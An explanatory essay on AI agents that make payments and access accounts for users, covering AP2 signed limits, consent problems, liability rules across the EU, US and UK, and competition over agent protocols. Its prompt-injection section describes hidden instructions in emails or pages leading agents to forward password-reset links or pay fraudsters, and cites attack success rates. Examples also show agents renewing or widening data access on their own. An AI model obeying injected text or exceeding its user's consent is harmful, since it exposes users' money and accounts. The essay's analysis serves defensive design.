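Ana also may not be the one who signs. In one version of AP2, she signs with a digital credential from an issuer the airline trusts, such as her bank. In the other, her agent's provider signs for her after she approves the terms on its screen. The airline then has to take the provider's word that she agreed, much as local phone companies once took a long-distance company's word that a customer wanted to switch.

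Shops and payment companies would also need to share what Ana authorised. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that they don't routinely do so today, and that EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is developing a framework for sharing this information. The FIDO Alliance is the industry association that now looks after AP2. Its chief technology officer, Kaushik, also finds that today's payment systems offer little support for verifiable evidence of what a user intended.

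### Seven problems without agreed answers

Limits are harder to write when the job isn't a single purchase. The Financial Data Exchange, or FDX (2026), is a non-profit whose standards for sharing financial data connect more than 114 million customer accounts in the US and Canada. In 2026 it asked banks, technology companies and others what AI agents would change, and received 30 written submissions. FDX drew seven problems from the responses:

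1. how to get meaningful consent when an agent's purpose keeps changing
2. when a human must be involved, and how to record what they agreed to
3. how companies should manage the risks they create for each other, such as prompt injection
4. what happens to stored data after a customer revokes access, and whether companies can train AI models on it
5. how to make official connections work better than logging in with customers' passwords
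6. whether banks should offer write access as well as read access
7. whether agents need an identity of their own

FDX found that respondents agreed on the problems but not on the solutions. For example, some wanted new signals to show which agent had acted, while others thought existing contracts and registration were enough.

The fifth and sixth problems are closely related. Most North American banks have not built write access for outsiders, apart from special partnerships, so a customer who wants an agent to pay bills may have to let it log in as them. FDX notes that some popular AI products refuse to log in to a bank with a customer's password, but open-source tools can do it. Banks report that this traffic is growing and that they have trouble telling it apart from human customers. If an API's permissions are too rigid to be useful, agents may bypass the API and the protection its limits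 provide.

### When the job keeps changing

FDX's *Agentic AI, Open Finance, & Technical Standards* (2026) gives the example of a customer who lets an assistant see a current account for budgeting, then asks it whether they are paying too much for insurance. To answer, the assistant needs older records that it has no permission to read. A traditional budgeting app rarely has this problem because its developers know in advance what data it needs.

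The assistant could ask for access to everything at the start, but the customer would hardly know what they had agreed to. It could instead ask for access for each task, but the customer might stop reading the requests. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but people who nearly always say yes are likely to miss the occasional request they should refuse.

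Letting the agent handle the requests makes this worse. In another of FDX's examples, a customer asks an assistant to keep a bank account connected to an app. A year later, the assistant renews the consent by itself, and six months after that, it lets the app see the customer's investments too. A renewal rule like the EU's 180-day one does little good if the agent can complete the renewal.

Ankit Agarwal, chief technology officer of the agent payments company Skyfire, warned on an FDX panel that the meaning of a broad instruction can become unclear over a long conversation. The agent may treat the instruction as permission to apply for a mortgage when the user thinks they are still comparing them. Nate Soffio of the identity company Prove suggested marking the point where browsing turns into an authorised action. This is fairly simple for a purchase, which requires a payment. It is harder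 when an agent gradually gathers more data, because no single step looks important.

An agent can also stay within its permissions and do something its user doesn't want. FDX describes an agent that is allowed to read an account and downloads the full transaction history every five minutes, when once a day would do. Each request is valid, but together they look like data harvesting. To catch this, a bank has to watch the pattern of requests as well as check each one.

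### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email, a product review or a web page. AI models receive this text through the same channel as their user's request, and they sometimes follow the hidden instructions.

Developers have reduced the risk but not removed it. In August 2025, Anthropic tested its browser agent on 123 cases. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. By November, it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, with better safeguards, and called this a meaningful risk. Later models may do better. At a 1% success rate, though, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent attacks would succeed (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>).

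A low attack success rate in one test may also not last once attackers adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adapting their methods to each defence. They beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although developers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and treats every AI agent as a potential attacker. Limits set by the user cap the damage. If a fake review leads an agent to buy bad headphones, the agent can't spend more than its user allowed or pay a seller the user didn't approve.

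This approach is sensible, but it leaves two gaps. The agent drafts the instructions that Ana signs, so an attacker who reaches the agent before she signs could change the draft. Ana would then have to notice the wrong payee on the approval screen. A spending limit also doesn't protect her email, because an attacker could trick the agent into forwarding a password-reset link without spending any money.

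Meta's security researchers proposed a stricter rule in October 2025. An unsupervised agent should have at most two of these abilities: reading text from untrusted sources, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with outsiders. Ana's agent needs all three to move her flight, because it reads her email, uses her accounts and changes her booking. Under this rule, a person would have to supervise it.

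### Which safeguards are worth the trouble?

For Ana's flight, one confirmation just before the agent commits would probably help most. It should show the new flight, the total price including fees, and what happens to the Thursday seat. If Ana read it carefully, she could catch every remaining error in the table. The confirmation has to come from the airline, the bank or a screen that the AI model doesn't control, because otherwise the agent could describe a €190 change as a €130 one. Nordic APIs points out that an existing standard lets a bank send an approval request to the customer's phone while the agent waits. AP2 also lets a shop or payment company require the user's approval for a purchase that would otherwise be unattended.

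If agents asked for confirmation at every step, users would soon stop reading the requests. Spending caps are better for small, routine purchases, because they need no attention and still apply when someone has taken over the agent. Ana might let her agent spend up to €50 a week on groceries and require it to ask her before buying anything else. A cap is less useful for rare, expensive purchases, since one high enough to cover a flight also allows an expensive mistake.

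Delays give people time to notice a problem, so they suit transfers to a new payee or a change to the phone number that a bank uses for security codes. Since 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A delay wouldn't suit Ana's booking, because the Friday seat might be gone before the delay ended. A right to cancel would serve her better. US rules require airlines to let customers hold or cancel a new booking for 24 hours without penalty, but only if they book at least a week before departure, and Ana's trip is too soon to qualify.

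Logs help people discover mistakes and prove what happened, but they don't prevent anything. They are most useful if the agent can't edit them and more than one company keeps a copy. AP2's signed receipts largely meet both conditions. However, AP2 doesn't specify how long companies must keep the receipts, how Ana could retrieve them, or who pays when a limit fails.

Ana should also be able to stop the agent in one step. For this errand, she has given it access to her email, calendar, airline and bank. An off switch at the agent provider would be quick, but it depends on the provider's systems working at a time when she may no longer trust them. AP2 has the same weakness because it relies on the agent to offer a way to manage active instructions. Switches at the four services would be more reliable, but Ana would have to find all of them. Having both is probably best, with the provider's switch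 also sending each service a message to cancel the agent's tokens. Nordic APIs mentions the OpenID Shared Signals standard, which could carry these messages.

Cancelling a token only stops future access. FDX describes an assistant that has already turned six months of a customer's transactions into summaries and spending patterns in its memory, which are harder to find and delete than a database record. FDX's standards have not historically covered deletion, so what the assistant must delete depends on privacy law and its provider's contracts.

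## Who bears the loss when an agent gets it wrong?

Suppose Ana's agent moves her flight to Friday but pays €410, although she set a limit of €150. Who bears the €260 loss depends mostly on how the agent paid and which country's law applies. In the EU, her bank must refund a payment she didn't authorise, but it isn't settled whether exceeding a limit makes a payment unauthorised. In the US, she would probably bear the loss if the agent paid from her bank account, but she might do better if it used a credit card.

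### The bank refunds first

Open banking has the clearest rule. Under PSD2, a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after the customer reports it, even if a licensed payment initiation service sent the order. If that service was at fault, it must then compensate the bank. The customer doesn't have to work out which company made the mistake. The bank can withhold the refund if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, but it must report those grounds to the authorities.

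PSD2 also puts the burden of proof on the companies. The bank has to show that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and had no technical fault. An outside firm has to show the same for the part it handled. Even then, a record of someone using Ana's card or password isn't necessarily enough to prove that she agreed to the payment.

Ana may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if the payment resulted from a lost or stolen card, unless she couldn't have noticed beforehand that the card was missing. She bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent with her security details.

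The bank's right to recover money from an outside firm is worth little if the firm can't pay. A fault that took €250 too much from each of 2,000 accounts would cost the firm €500,000, ten times the capital that PSD2 requires. These firms must therefore carry insurance, or a similar guarantee, that covers their liability for refunds. The law firm Taylor Wessing argues that an AI company can hardly offer a complete payment agent in the EU without a licence or a licensed partner. If it uses a partner, the partner's insurance may be the only insurance available.

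### What the new EU regulation changes

The Payment Services Regulation, which isn't law yet, keeps the rule that the bank refunds first. Berryman reports that the chair of the European Parliament's economic committee said in May that she would recommend accepting the text unamended.

PSD2 requires banks to prove that they authenticated a payment. Under the European Parliament's *Provisional Agreement Resulting from Interinstitutional Negotiations* (2026), they will have to prove that the customer authorised it. This matters for agents because an agent can pass every security check and still pay the wrong amount. The bank will also have to ask Ana what happened before deciding against her, and her silence alone won't count against her. She will have 18 months to complain instead of 13.

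Banks will also have to let customers set spending limits, and refuse any payment that exceeds them. If someone raises a limit remotely, the increase normally takes effect after four hours, so a thief can't raise it and spend the money immediately. Limits can differ between payment methods, so Ana could give her agent its own card with a €150 limit and still pay her rent from the same account. The bank would then reject the €410 payment, and there would be no loss.

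The regulation will also let banks delay a refund for up to 15 business days to investigate when they have objective reasons to suspect gross negligence, and not only when they suspect fraud. A bank might argue that giving an agent an unrestricted login was grossly negligent, though that argument will probably weaken as more people use agents.

### Did Ana authorise the €410?

These refund rules help Ana only if the payment was unauthorised. Taylor Wessing argues that a purchase that doesn't meet all of the customer's criteria is generally unauthorised under PSD2, so the payment firm that let the customer use the agent bears the loss.

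This argument is convincing if the payment firm knew the criteria. Under PSD2, customers give consent in the form they have agreed with their payment firm. If Ana's bank had agreed to accept payments of up to €150 from her agent, a €410 payment would clearly be outside her consent. But if she only typed the limit into a chat with the agent, the bank could reply that it received a valid order and was never told of a limit.

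Pinsent Masons, another law firm, gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend up to £100 a month. The user doesn't approve individual purchases, so it is unclear which would be unauthorised. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) describes similar cases, such as an agent that pays a genuine invoice twice after misreading an update, or one that interprets its instructions differently after its model changes. Ashfords also notes that the UK government asked in July 2026 whether its rules on consent and liability need to change for agents.

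Another EU rule might help Ana even if she did authorise the payment. Customers have eight weeks to request a refund of a payment that went through the seller, such as a card payment, if their authorisation didn't specify the exact amount and the amount was more than they could reasonably have expected. "Up to €150" isn't an exact amount, and €410 is far above it. But the bank could answer that the agent approved exactly €410 at the checkout. The claim would then depend on whether the authorisation was Ana's instruction to her agent or the agent's click on "pay".

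### Giving an agent the keys in the US

In the US, Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. It counts a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it "without actual authority" and the consumer gets no benefit from it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021). But if the consumer gave that person the means of access to the account, the consumer is responsible for what that person does with it until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. If Ana lends her brother her card to withdraw $50 and he takes $500, the bank doesn't owe her the other $450.

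Regulation E defines a person as a human or an organisation, so the agent itself doesn't qualify. A court might treat the agent as Ana's tool, as the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's Assistant, in which case Ana would have initiated the payment herself. Or it might treat the company that runs the agent as the person who initiated the payment, but Ana gave that company access to her account, so the exception would apply. Ana would bear the loss in both cases. The bank could also argue that she benefited from the payment because she got a flight.

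Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) likewise considers the question largely settled in favour of banks. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) says more cautiously that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes. Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) instead warns that agents could dramatically increase what banks owe. The most promising argument for that result may involve tokens with spending limits. If Ana gave the agent provider a token limited to $150 and a fault let it spend $410, she could argue that she never gave the provider the means to make that payment.

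Regulators haven't settled who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. Chargeflow (2026), a payment disputes company, found no rule or guidance on AI agents from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as of November 2026. It also reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said in September that it was not the time for new laws on agents, but warned companies not to use agents to avoid blame.

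### Credit cards and tricked customers

Regulation Z, which governs US credit cards, treats a payment as authorised if the person making it had "apparent authority", meaning they reasonably seemed to have permission. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that goes beyond its instructions. But cardholders can also dispute a purchase they didn't accept or the seller didn't deliver as agreed. Goodwin expects that some people will claim a failed delivery when they simply dislike what their agent chose.

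When such a dispute succeeds, the seller bears the loss in practice, so a shop can end up paying for a mistake by an agent it didn't choose. Large shops may be able to pass the cost to the agent provider by contract, but small ones have less bargaining power.

The big card networks also protect cardholders beyond what the law requires. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, they promise cardholders no liability for unauthorised payments and give them extra rights to dispute charges, which merchants' fees help to fund. New payment systems for agents, including some that use cryptocurrency, may be cheaper but might not offer the same protection. If Ana's agent chooses the cheapest way to pay, she could save a small fee but lose the right to a refund.

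When a fraudster tricks someone in the UK into making a bank transfer, the victim's bank must in most cases reimburse them, up to £85,000. The bank that received the money pays half of the reimbursement because it gave the fraudster an account. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) suggests that regulators could allocate losses from agent payment fraud in a similar way.

That would make sense when a criminal has deceived an agent, since both banks had a chance to notice the fraud, but it makes little sense when an agent has misread a limit. In that case, the airline's bank did nothing wrong, and the agent provider could have prevented the mistake but would pay nothing unless the banks had a contract with it. Freshfields suggests that banks negotiate such contracts.

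### Does Ana still owe the airline?

A refund from the bank doesn't settle whether Ana has a contract with the airline. If she does, the airline could ask her to pay the €410 some other way.

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It allows two computer programs to form a contract even if no human reviews the terms. The official commentary treats a program as a tool of whoever uses it, so a contract made by an AI agent would generally bind the person using it.

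Under the same law, a person who makes an error while dealing with a company's automated system can cancel if the system gave them no chance to correct it. They must report the error promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. This helps a person who types 100 instead of 10, but it is less useful to Ana, because her agent made the error and the airline's website probably had a confirmation page. That page would help a human catch a mistake, but an agent working from the wrong limit will confirm the wrong price.

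Another provision could matter more as signed instructions become common. If two parties agree on a procedure for catching errors and one skips it, the other can cancel a transaction if the procedure would have caught the error. So if the airline had agreed to check prices against Ana's signed limit but didn't, she could probably cancel the contract.

Without such an agreement, courts may refuse to undo an agent's mistake. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault at an exchange led software to trade cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. Singapore's highest court held that the exchange should not have cancelled the trades. The court considered what the programmer of the winning side's software had known, and found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake. The same reasoning could count against Ana, because an airline's programmers would not know her budget.

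Companies are also responsible for what their own software tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after booking, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

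The decision doesn't bind other courts, but the principle is hard to dispute. An agent provider would have no more success than Air Canada in claiming that its agent was a separate legal entity. It would do better to argue that the agent was working for Ana, whereas Air Canada's chatbot plainly worked for the airline.

### Why product liability law won't cover the €260

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies from December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so people can claim for harm caused by a defect without proving that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the technology makes that excessively difficult to prove. These rules would help Ana, who cannot find out why her agent misread a number.

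But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes damage to the defective product itself, to property used only for work, and to data used for work. Ana might have a claim if her agent turned off her heating in January and a burst pipe damaged her flat, or if it deleted her family photos. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, so she has no claim under it for an expensive flight.

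The directive also applies only to products that reach the market after December 9. Muse and Dots came out earlier, but a substantial software update can make an older product count as new.

To recover financial losses, Ana would have to rely on her contract with the agent provider or on national negligence law. EU law requires digital services to work as promised, but the remedies it guarantees are a repair, a lower price or an end to the contract. A discount on a $20 subscription would cover little of the €260. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

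### Four ways to pay €410

Suppose the €410 payment came about in one of these ways:

1. The agent recorded Ana's €150 limit as €450.
2. Ana told the agent, "Try to keep it around €150, but I have to be there on Friday."
3. A fake airline page deceived the agent, which sent €410 to a fraudster. Ana's flight didn't change.
4. The airline's website showed a price of €140, the agent accepted it, and the airline charged €410.

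The table shows who would probably bear the loss under the payment rules, before any claim against the agent provider:

| What went wrong | EU bank payment | US debit card or transfer | US credit card | UK bank transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread limit | Payment firm if it knew the limit; otherwise unclear | Ana | Probably Ana | As in the EU |
| Unclear instruction | Probably Ana | Ana | Probably Ana | Probably Ana |
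| Fake page | Unclear | Probably Ana | The fraudster or its bank | The two banks, if the rule covers deceived agents |
| Wrong price | Airline | Airline | Airline | Airline |

The misread limit is the agent provider's mistake, but none of these payment rules clearly gives Ana a claim against a provider that isn't a payment firm. She would have to sue for breach of contract or negligence, which hardly anyone would do for €260.

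A human assistant given the same unclear instruction might also have paid €410. In a similar example from Goodwin, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs and recheck their bags. The passenger could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. According to Goodwin, US statutes don't settle such disputes between users and agent providers, so courts would have to consider what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Ana's agent could have avoided the problem by asking whether €410 was too much.

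The biggest gaps are in the case of the fake page. Under the new EU regulation, a payment is unauthorised if a third party "initiated or modified" it without the customer's consent. That may cover hidden text that made the agent replace the airline's account number with the fraudster's. It is less likely to cover a page that simply offered a fake service, because the agent then started the payment itself. The regulation also gives consumers a full refund when a fraudster impersonates their bank, provided they report it to the police and weren't grossly negligent. That right doesn't apply when the fraudster impersonates an airline. The bank may still owe Ana a refund if it had good reason to suspect the payment and let it through.

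The UK's reimbursement rule protects consumers whom fraudsters deceive, but a bank could object that the fraudster deceived Ana's software and never dealt with her. It would be strange to reimburse people who fall for a fake page themselves but not people whose agents do, so regulators should probably close this gap. A US credit card would protect Ana better than a debit card, because she could dispute the charge on the grounds that she never got what she paid for.

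The wrong price is the easiest case. The agent agreed to pay €140, a plausible price for changing a flight, so the airline would struggle to call it an obvious error. Ana could reclaim the overcharge under any of the four regimes, but she would need proof of what the website showed, which may exist only in the agent provider's logs. If the airline had signed its offer, as AP2 requires, there would be much less to dispute.

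### What the companies promise now

Visa and Mastercard have both issued rules or guidance on agent payments. According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that offer such payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. A company that complies will probably avoid fines from the network, but users can still sue it if the agent exceeds its authority. The rules should prevent some losses and make others easier to prove, but they don't guarantee that Ana will get her money back.

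AI companies' standard terms promise much less. In 2025, OpenAI's terms for US users limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, and only after showing that OpenAI was liable at all. The terms also disclaimed any promise that the service would be accurate. Courts in the EU can strike out terms that unfairly limit consumers' rights.

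Ashfords warns that each company in the chain may describe itself as a limited technical intermediary, so that every contract places responsibility on somebody else. Pinsent Masons reports a similar concern and a proposal that contracts should specify when an agent is acting for the consumer and how the companies will share losses. The AI AGENT Act covers agents' access to services but doesn't settle who bears the loss.

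### Who should pay?

The agent provider should usually bear the loss when its agent breaks a clear limit. The provider can test the agent on thousands of purchases and enforce the limit with ordinary software that the AI model can't override. Ana can't do either, and the airline and the bank can't enforce a limit that nobody has sent them.

The provider also holds the evidence, since it keeps the logs of what Ana asked for and what the agent did. If Ana had to prove her case, the provider could win by keeping poor records. It would be better to make the provider prove that the agent followed her instructions, as PSD2 makes payment firms prove that their part of a payment worked.

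Providers can spread the cost too. If one purchase in 1,000 goes wrong by €260, refunds would cost the provider 26 cents per purchase, which a small commission could easily cover. Ashfords worries that useful automation could become uneconomic if providers had to pay for every unexpected outcome. Refunds would cost €13 per purchase if agents failed once in 20 purchases, but a provider with that error rate probably shouldn't let its agents spend money yet.

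A more serious problem is that many agents can fail at once. A faulty model update could cause a million agents to misread limits on the same day, and insurers dislike losses that occur together. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large US insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from business policies. Providers may therefore need to cap their agents' total spending until an update has proved reliable.

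Users should bear some losses. If Ana gives a vague instruction and the agent interprets it reasonably, it is fair for her to pay. Otherwise she could let the agent book anything and claim a refund whenever she regretted the price. She could also bear the first €50 of other losses, as she may have to when someone steals her card. That would give her a reason to read confirmations. A person who runs their own agent on their own computer has no provider to claim from, and would have to bear the losses from its mistakes.

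Services should pay for their own errors, such as an airline quoting the wrong price, and for ignoring a limit they had agreed to check. Making shops pay for other mistakes, as US card disputes often do, punishes them for errors they could not have prevented and gives them a good reason to keep agents out.

The same is true of banks. They can refund Ana quickly because she already has an account with them and they handle disputes every day. But if they can't recover the money, they will want to block agents, and Goodwin notes that they can restrict the use of their cards for agent payments. PSD2 avoids this problem with licensed firms by letting the bank claim from an insured company. Lawmakers could extend that approach by requiring any provider whose agents make payments to carry insurance and letting banks recover refunds directly from the provider.

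Losses from fraud are harder to assign, because the provider, Ana's bank and the fraudster's bank could each have stopped it. The UK splits the loss equally between the two banks, which leaves out the provider, the only one of the three that can make the agent harder to fool. Splitting the loss three ways would give each of them a reason to improve.

Refunds alone may not be enough to make providers careful. Few users will notice if an agent regularly pays €5 too much. If only one in ten complains, a provider that refunds every complaint bears a tenth of the losses its agents cause. The FCC made phone companies that switched customers without permission ("slamming") pay more than they had collected, and regulators could treat agent providers the same way.

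## Do open protocols spread control or concentrate it?

Ana can also punish a careless agent provider by switching to a competitor, but switching only helps if the competitor's agent can reach the same services. Open protocols should make that easier, because any company can implement them. But in payments and email, a few companies attracted most of the users even though anyone could join. With AI agents, power seems most likely to concentrate in the companies that supply the agents.

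### The case that agents will open closed platforms

Marro and Torr (2025), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, argue that agents will open up walled gardens, which are platforms that make it hard for users to leave or to connect other products. Platforms stay closed partly because connecting two systems is expensive. Programmers have to match up the data formats and repair the connector whenever either side changes. A popular platform also has little reason to pay for a connection that helps its users leave.

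Agents weaken two obstacles to interoperability, the work of connecting services and the lack of an API. A language model can read the documentation of two APIs and write the code that links them, which makes connecting them much less work. If a platform has no API, the agent can use its website, and the platform can't easily hide from agents what it has to show to people. Marro and Torr cite WebArena, a test in which agents carry out tasks on websites. The agents' success rate rose from about 9% in 2023 to 72% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78%. Marro and Torr conclude that interoperability is becoming "effectively unavoidable", and that people will find it easier to use several services at once or to leave one for another.

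They also think agents can achieve this faster than regulators. They argue that by the time a new law takes effect, the dominant platforms may be even harder to challenge.

The argument is convincing about cost but less so about permission. Amazon blocked Muse because it didn't want Meta's agent on its site, however well Muse could use websites. Marro and Torr expect such resistance. They accept that platforms have to recover their costs, and say that agents should respect the same billing, rate limits and contracts as human developers. But if a platform's contract bans agents or sets a high fee for each request, an agent that respects the contract can't open up the platform.

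### The case that platforms will own the agents

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) is concerned less with whether agents can get into platforms than with whom they will serve. It distinguishes a representative, such as a lawyer, who acts for one side, from a go-between, who deals with both sides and may profit from each. Today's platforms are go-betweens that take a cut of transactions between buyers and sellers and set the rules under which the two can meet.

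Kapoor and colleagues expect the first successful agents to be "platform agents", which companies like Google, Amazon and Meta control and run in their own interests. These companies already have the users and data about how people work and shop. They can buy or undercut smaller rivals, and they need to earn back the billions they have invested in AI. Newer companies such as OpenAI have similar incentives, because they want to become platforms themselves.

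A platform agent could steer its user more effectively than a website can. Someone shopping on a website can look at other sites before buying, but someone who asks an agent for headphones may see only the pair it picked, and may not know that the seller paid for the recommendation. The agent also collects information about its user with every errand. After a few years, it may have so much that a new agent would seem far less useful.

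Kapoor and colleagues' alternative is an "agent advocate", which acts only for its user and runs on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud. They want governments to fund capable open models and the computing power to run them, since a small company that depends on a platform's model could lose access to it. They also want regulators to stop platforms from blocking agents. Agents would carry credentials, and independent clearinghouses would check transactions for fraud and collusion.

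The launch of Muse supports their forecast. The new agent attracted millions of people within weeks, but the company behind it already had billions of users on its other apps.

The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest. Marro and Torr accept that lock-in could move from platforms to agents, and Kapoor and colleagues agree that agents could help people escape platforms. They disagree mainly about what will happen if nobody intervenes.

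### Cheap switching at one layer, expensive at the next

Suppose Ana would have to rebuild her playlists if she left a music service, and she values that effort at €60. If she compares the options over a year, the service can charge her up to €5 a month more than an equally good rival before leaving is worthwhile. An agent that moves the playlists for her might reduce the €60 to €6, which would limit the extra charge to 50 cents a month.

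But if leaving the agent would cost Ana €60, because it has learned her habits, the agent provider now has the €5 of power over her that the music service lost. Even if the agent is free, the provider could use that power by sending her to shops that pay it commission, until she is almost €5 a month worse off.

IBM built its 1981 personal computer mostly from parts that other companies could also buy, and competitors soon sold compatible machines. Prices fell, but nearly all the machines needed Microsoft's operating system and an Intel-designed or compatible processor, so Microsoft and Intel made much of the industry's profit.

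A lot of money depends on people not switching. In *Call my agentic AI*, Birch reports that US savers could earn more than 5% a year when the average account paid 0.53%, a loss of around $450 a year for someone with $10,000 in the average account. Birch expects agents to move such savings automatically. If they do, customers could collect the extra interest, or agent providers could take part of it by charging banks for referrals.

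### Five places where control can settle

An open protocol lets any company build a compatible product. It doesn't stop one company from controlling something else that everyone needs:

| Point of control | What its holder can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Decide what the protocol supports, and how soon | The maintainers of MCP |
| Register of trusted agents | Cut an agent off from many services at once | Cloudflare's list of verified bots |
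| Certification | Set the tests and fees for joining | Visa's vetting of shopping agents |
| Default assistant | Reach people who never choose an agent | Gemini on Android phones |
| Payment or ranking | Take a share of sales, or choose which sellers users see | Meta's planned commission on Muse's sales |

The specification is probably the easiest of these to escape. If its maintainers abuse their position, other companies can copy the protocol and change it. The copy is only useful if enough companies move to it, but large technology companies can organise that among themselves.

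A default is much harder to escape. Scott Morton (2026) points out in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* that most people use only one phone, so an assistant that doesn't work well on that phone can't reach them. Android allows only one default assistant at a time, and access to a store of data from the user's apps has depended on holding that role. Google also paid tens of billions of dollars a year to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Scott Morton fears that the same could happen with agents, with the default assistant getting the most users, learning from them and improving until competitors can't catch up. The European Commission has moved to open Android to rival assistants for this reason.

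A company can also add its own review process to an open protocol. OpenAI built ChatGPT's apps on MCP, but when it began accepting apps from outside developers in December 2025, it reviewed them before listing them in its directory. The review protects users from malicious apps, but a developer can fully follow the open specification and still not reach ChatGPT's users through the directory.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that the clearinghouses they propose wouldn't turn into new platforms, because each would do only one job. Payment cards give a reason to doubt this. Visa's network also does mostly one job, but it carried more than 60% of US debit payments, and in 2024 the US Justice Department sued Visa for allegedly monopolising them.

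### Who runs the agent protocols?

MCP connects agents to services, and A2A connects agents to each other. Two newer protocols cover shopping. OpenAI and Stripe, a payments company, launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025. Google followed in January 2026 with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which it developed with Shopify, Walmart and others.

| Protocol | Who started it | Who steers it | Signs of use |
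|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Anthropic | Its maintainers, within the Agentic AI Foundation | Over 10,000 active servers at the end of 2025 |
| A2A | Google | Its technical committee, within the Agentic AI Foundation since 2026 | Huawei and Tencent use it to link phone assistants to apps |
| ACP | OpenAI and Stripe | Mainly its two founders | Walmart tried it for checkout inside ChatGPT |
| UCP | Google, with Shopify and others | A council that includes Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 26 websites in a scan of over 3 million in May 2026 |

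Marro and Torr worried that MCP and A2A each came from a single company. Anthropic has since handed MCP, and Google A2A, to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software and set up the Agentic AI Foundation. A2A began there as a separate project, but in 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation, which already housed MCP, announced that it had taken in A2A. At its launch, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) named eight top-tier members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It had 146 members by February 2026 (Techzine, *Agentic AI Foundation, the home of MCP, grows to 146 members*), and 43 more had joined by May (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members*, 2026).

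Members' fees fund the foundation. In the Linux Foundation's usual arrangement, each top-tier member appoints a director, while the lower tiers together elect a few. The largest companies therefore have the most say over the budget and over which projects the foundation accepts. The board doesn't write the protocols, however. MCP's maintainers kept control of its technical direction after the move, and under the rules they published in 2025, its lead maintainers, who then came from Anthropic, could veto any decision.

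This still looks like a success for openness. It's FOSS's *Linux Foundation Launches Agentic AI Foundation with Industry-Wide Support* reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had all adopted MCP, which their competitor Anthropic invented. If Anthropic changed MCP to suit its own agent, the companies behind those products have the engineers to build an alternative. A small company that disliked a change would have less influence.

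But the foundation's members don't have to let agents use their services. The foundation's board chair, David Nalley, works for Amazon's cloud business, while Amazon's shop blocks Muse. JPMorgan Chase joined in February, a few months after it signed agreements that make aggregators pay for customers' data.

The shopping protocols differ in how much control they leave with their founders. Under UCP, a shop posts a file on its website listing the services it offers to agents and the payment methods it accepts, and any compatible agent can read it. Under ACP, a shop must apply to join a programme and regularly send in its catalogue. Marro and Torr's universal adapter could translate a shop's product data between the two protocols' formats, but the shop would still have to be accepted into ACP's programme.

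In April 2026, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined the council that steers UCP, according to PPC Land. Stripe also helped create ACP, so it can earn money from payments whichever protocol becomes dominant. UCP relies on A2A and on AP2, Google's protocol for signed spending limits.

So far, neither shopping protocol has given anyone much power over shops. A scan in May found very few UCP users, though the protocol had launched only four months earlier. PPC Land also reports that in Walmart's early tests, visitors were about a third as likely to buy through checkout inside ChatGPT as through ordinary links to Walmart's website. Shops can ignore a sales channel like that, but not if a quarter of their customers start using it.

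### India's open payments and its two big apps

India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) is close to an open protocol for everyone. It lets people pay from almost any bank account with any approved app, and users of a tiny app can pay users of the largest one. UPI carried 24.72 billion payments in November 2026 and 86.7% of India's payment transactions in the first half of the year, according to Free Press Journal's *Scan, Pay, Repeat! India's UPI Transactions Surge 21% To 24.72 Billion* (2026).

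Most UPI payments go through two apps. Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026) reports that PhonePe handled 45.1% of the volume in October 2026 and Google Pay 31.9%. Two years earlier, their shares were 47.7% and 37.4%.

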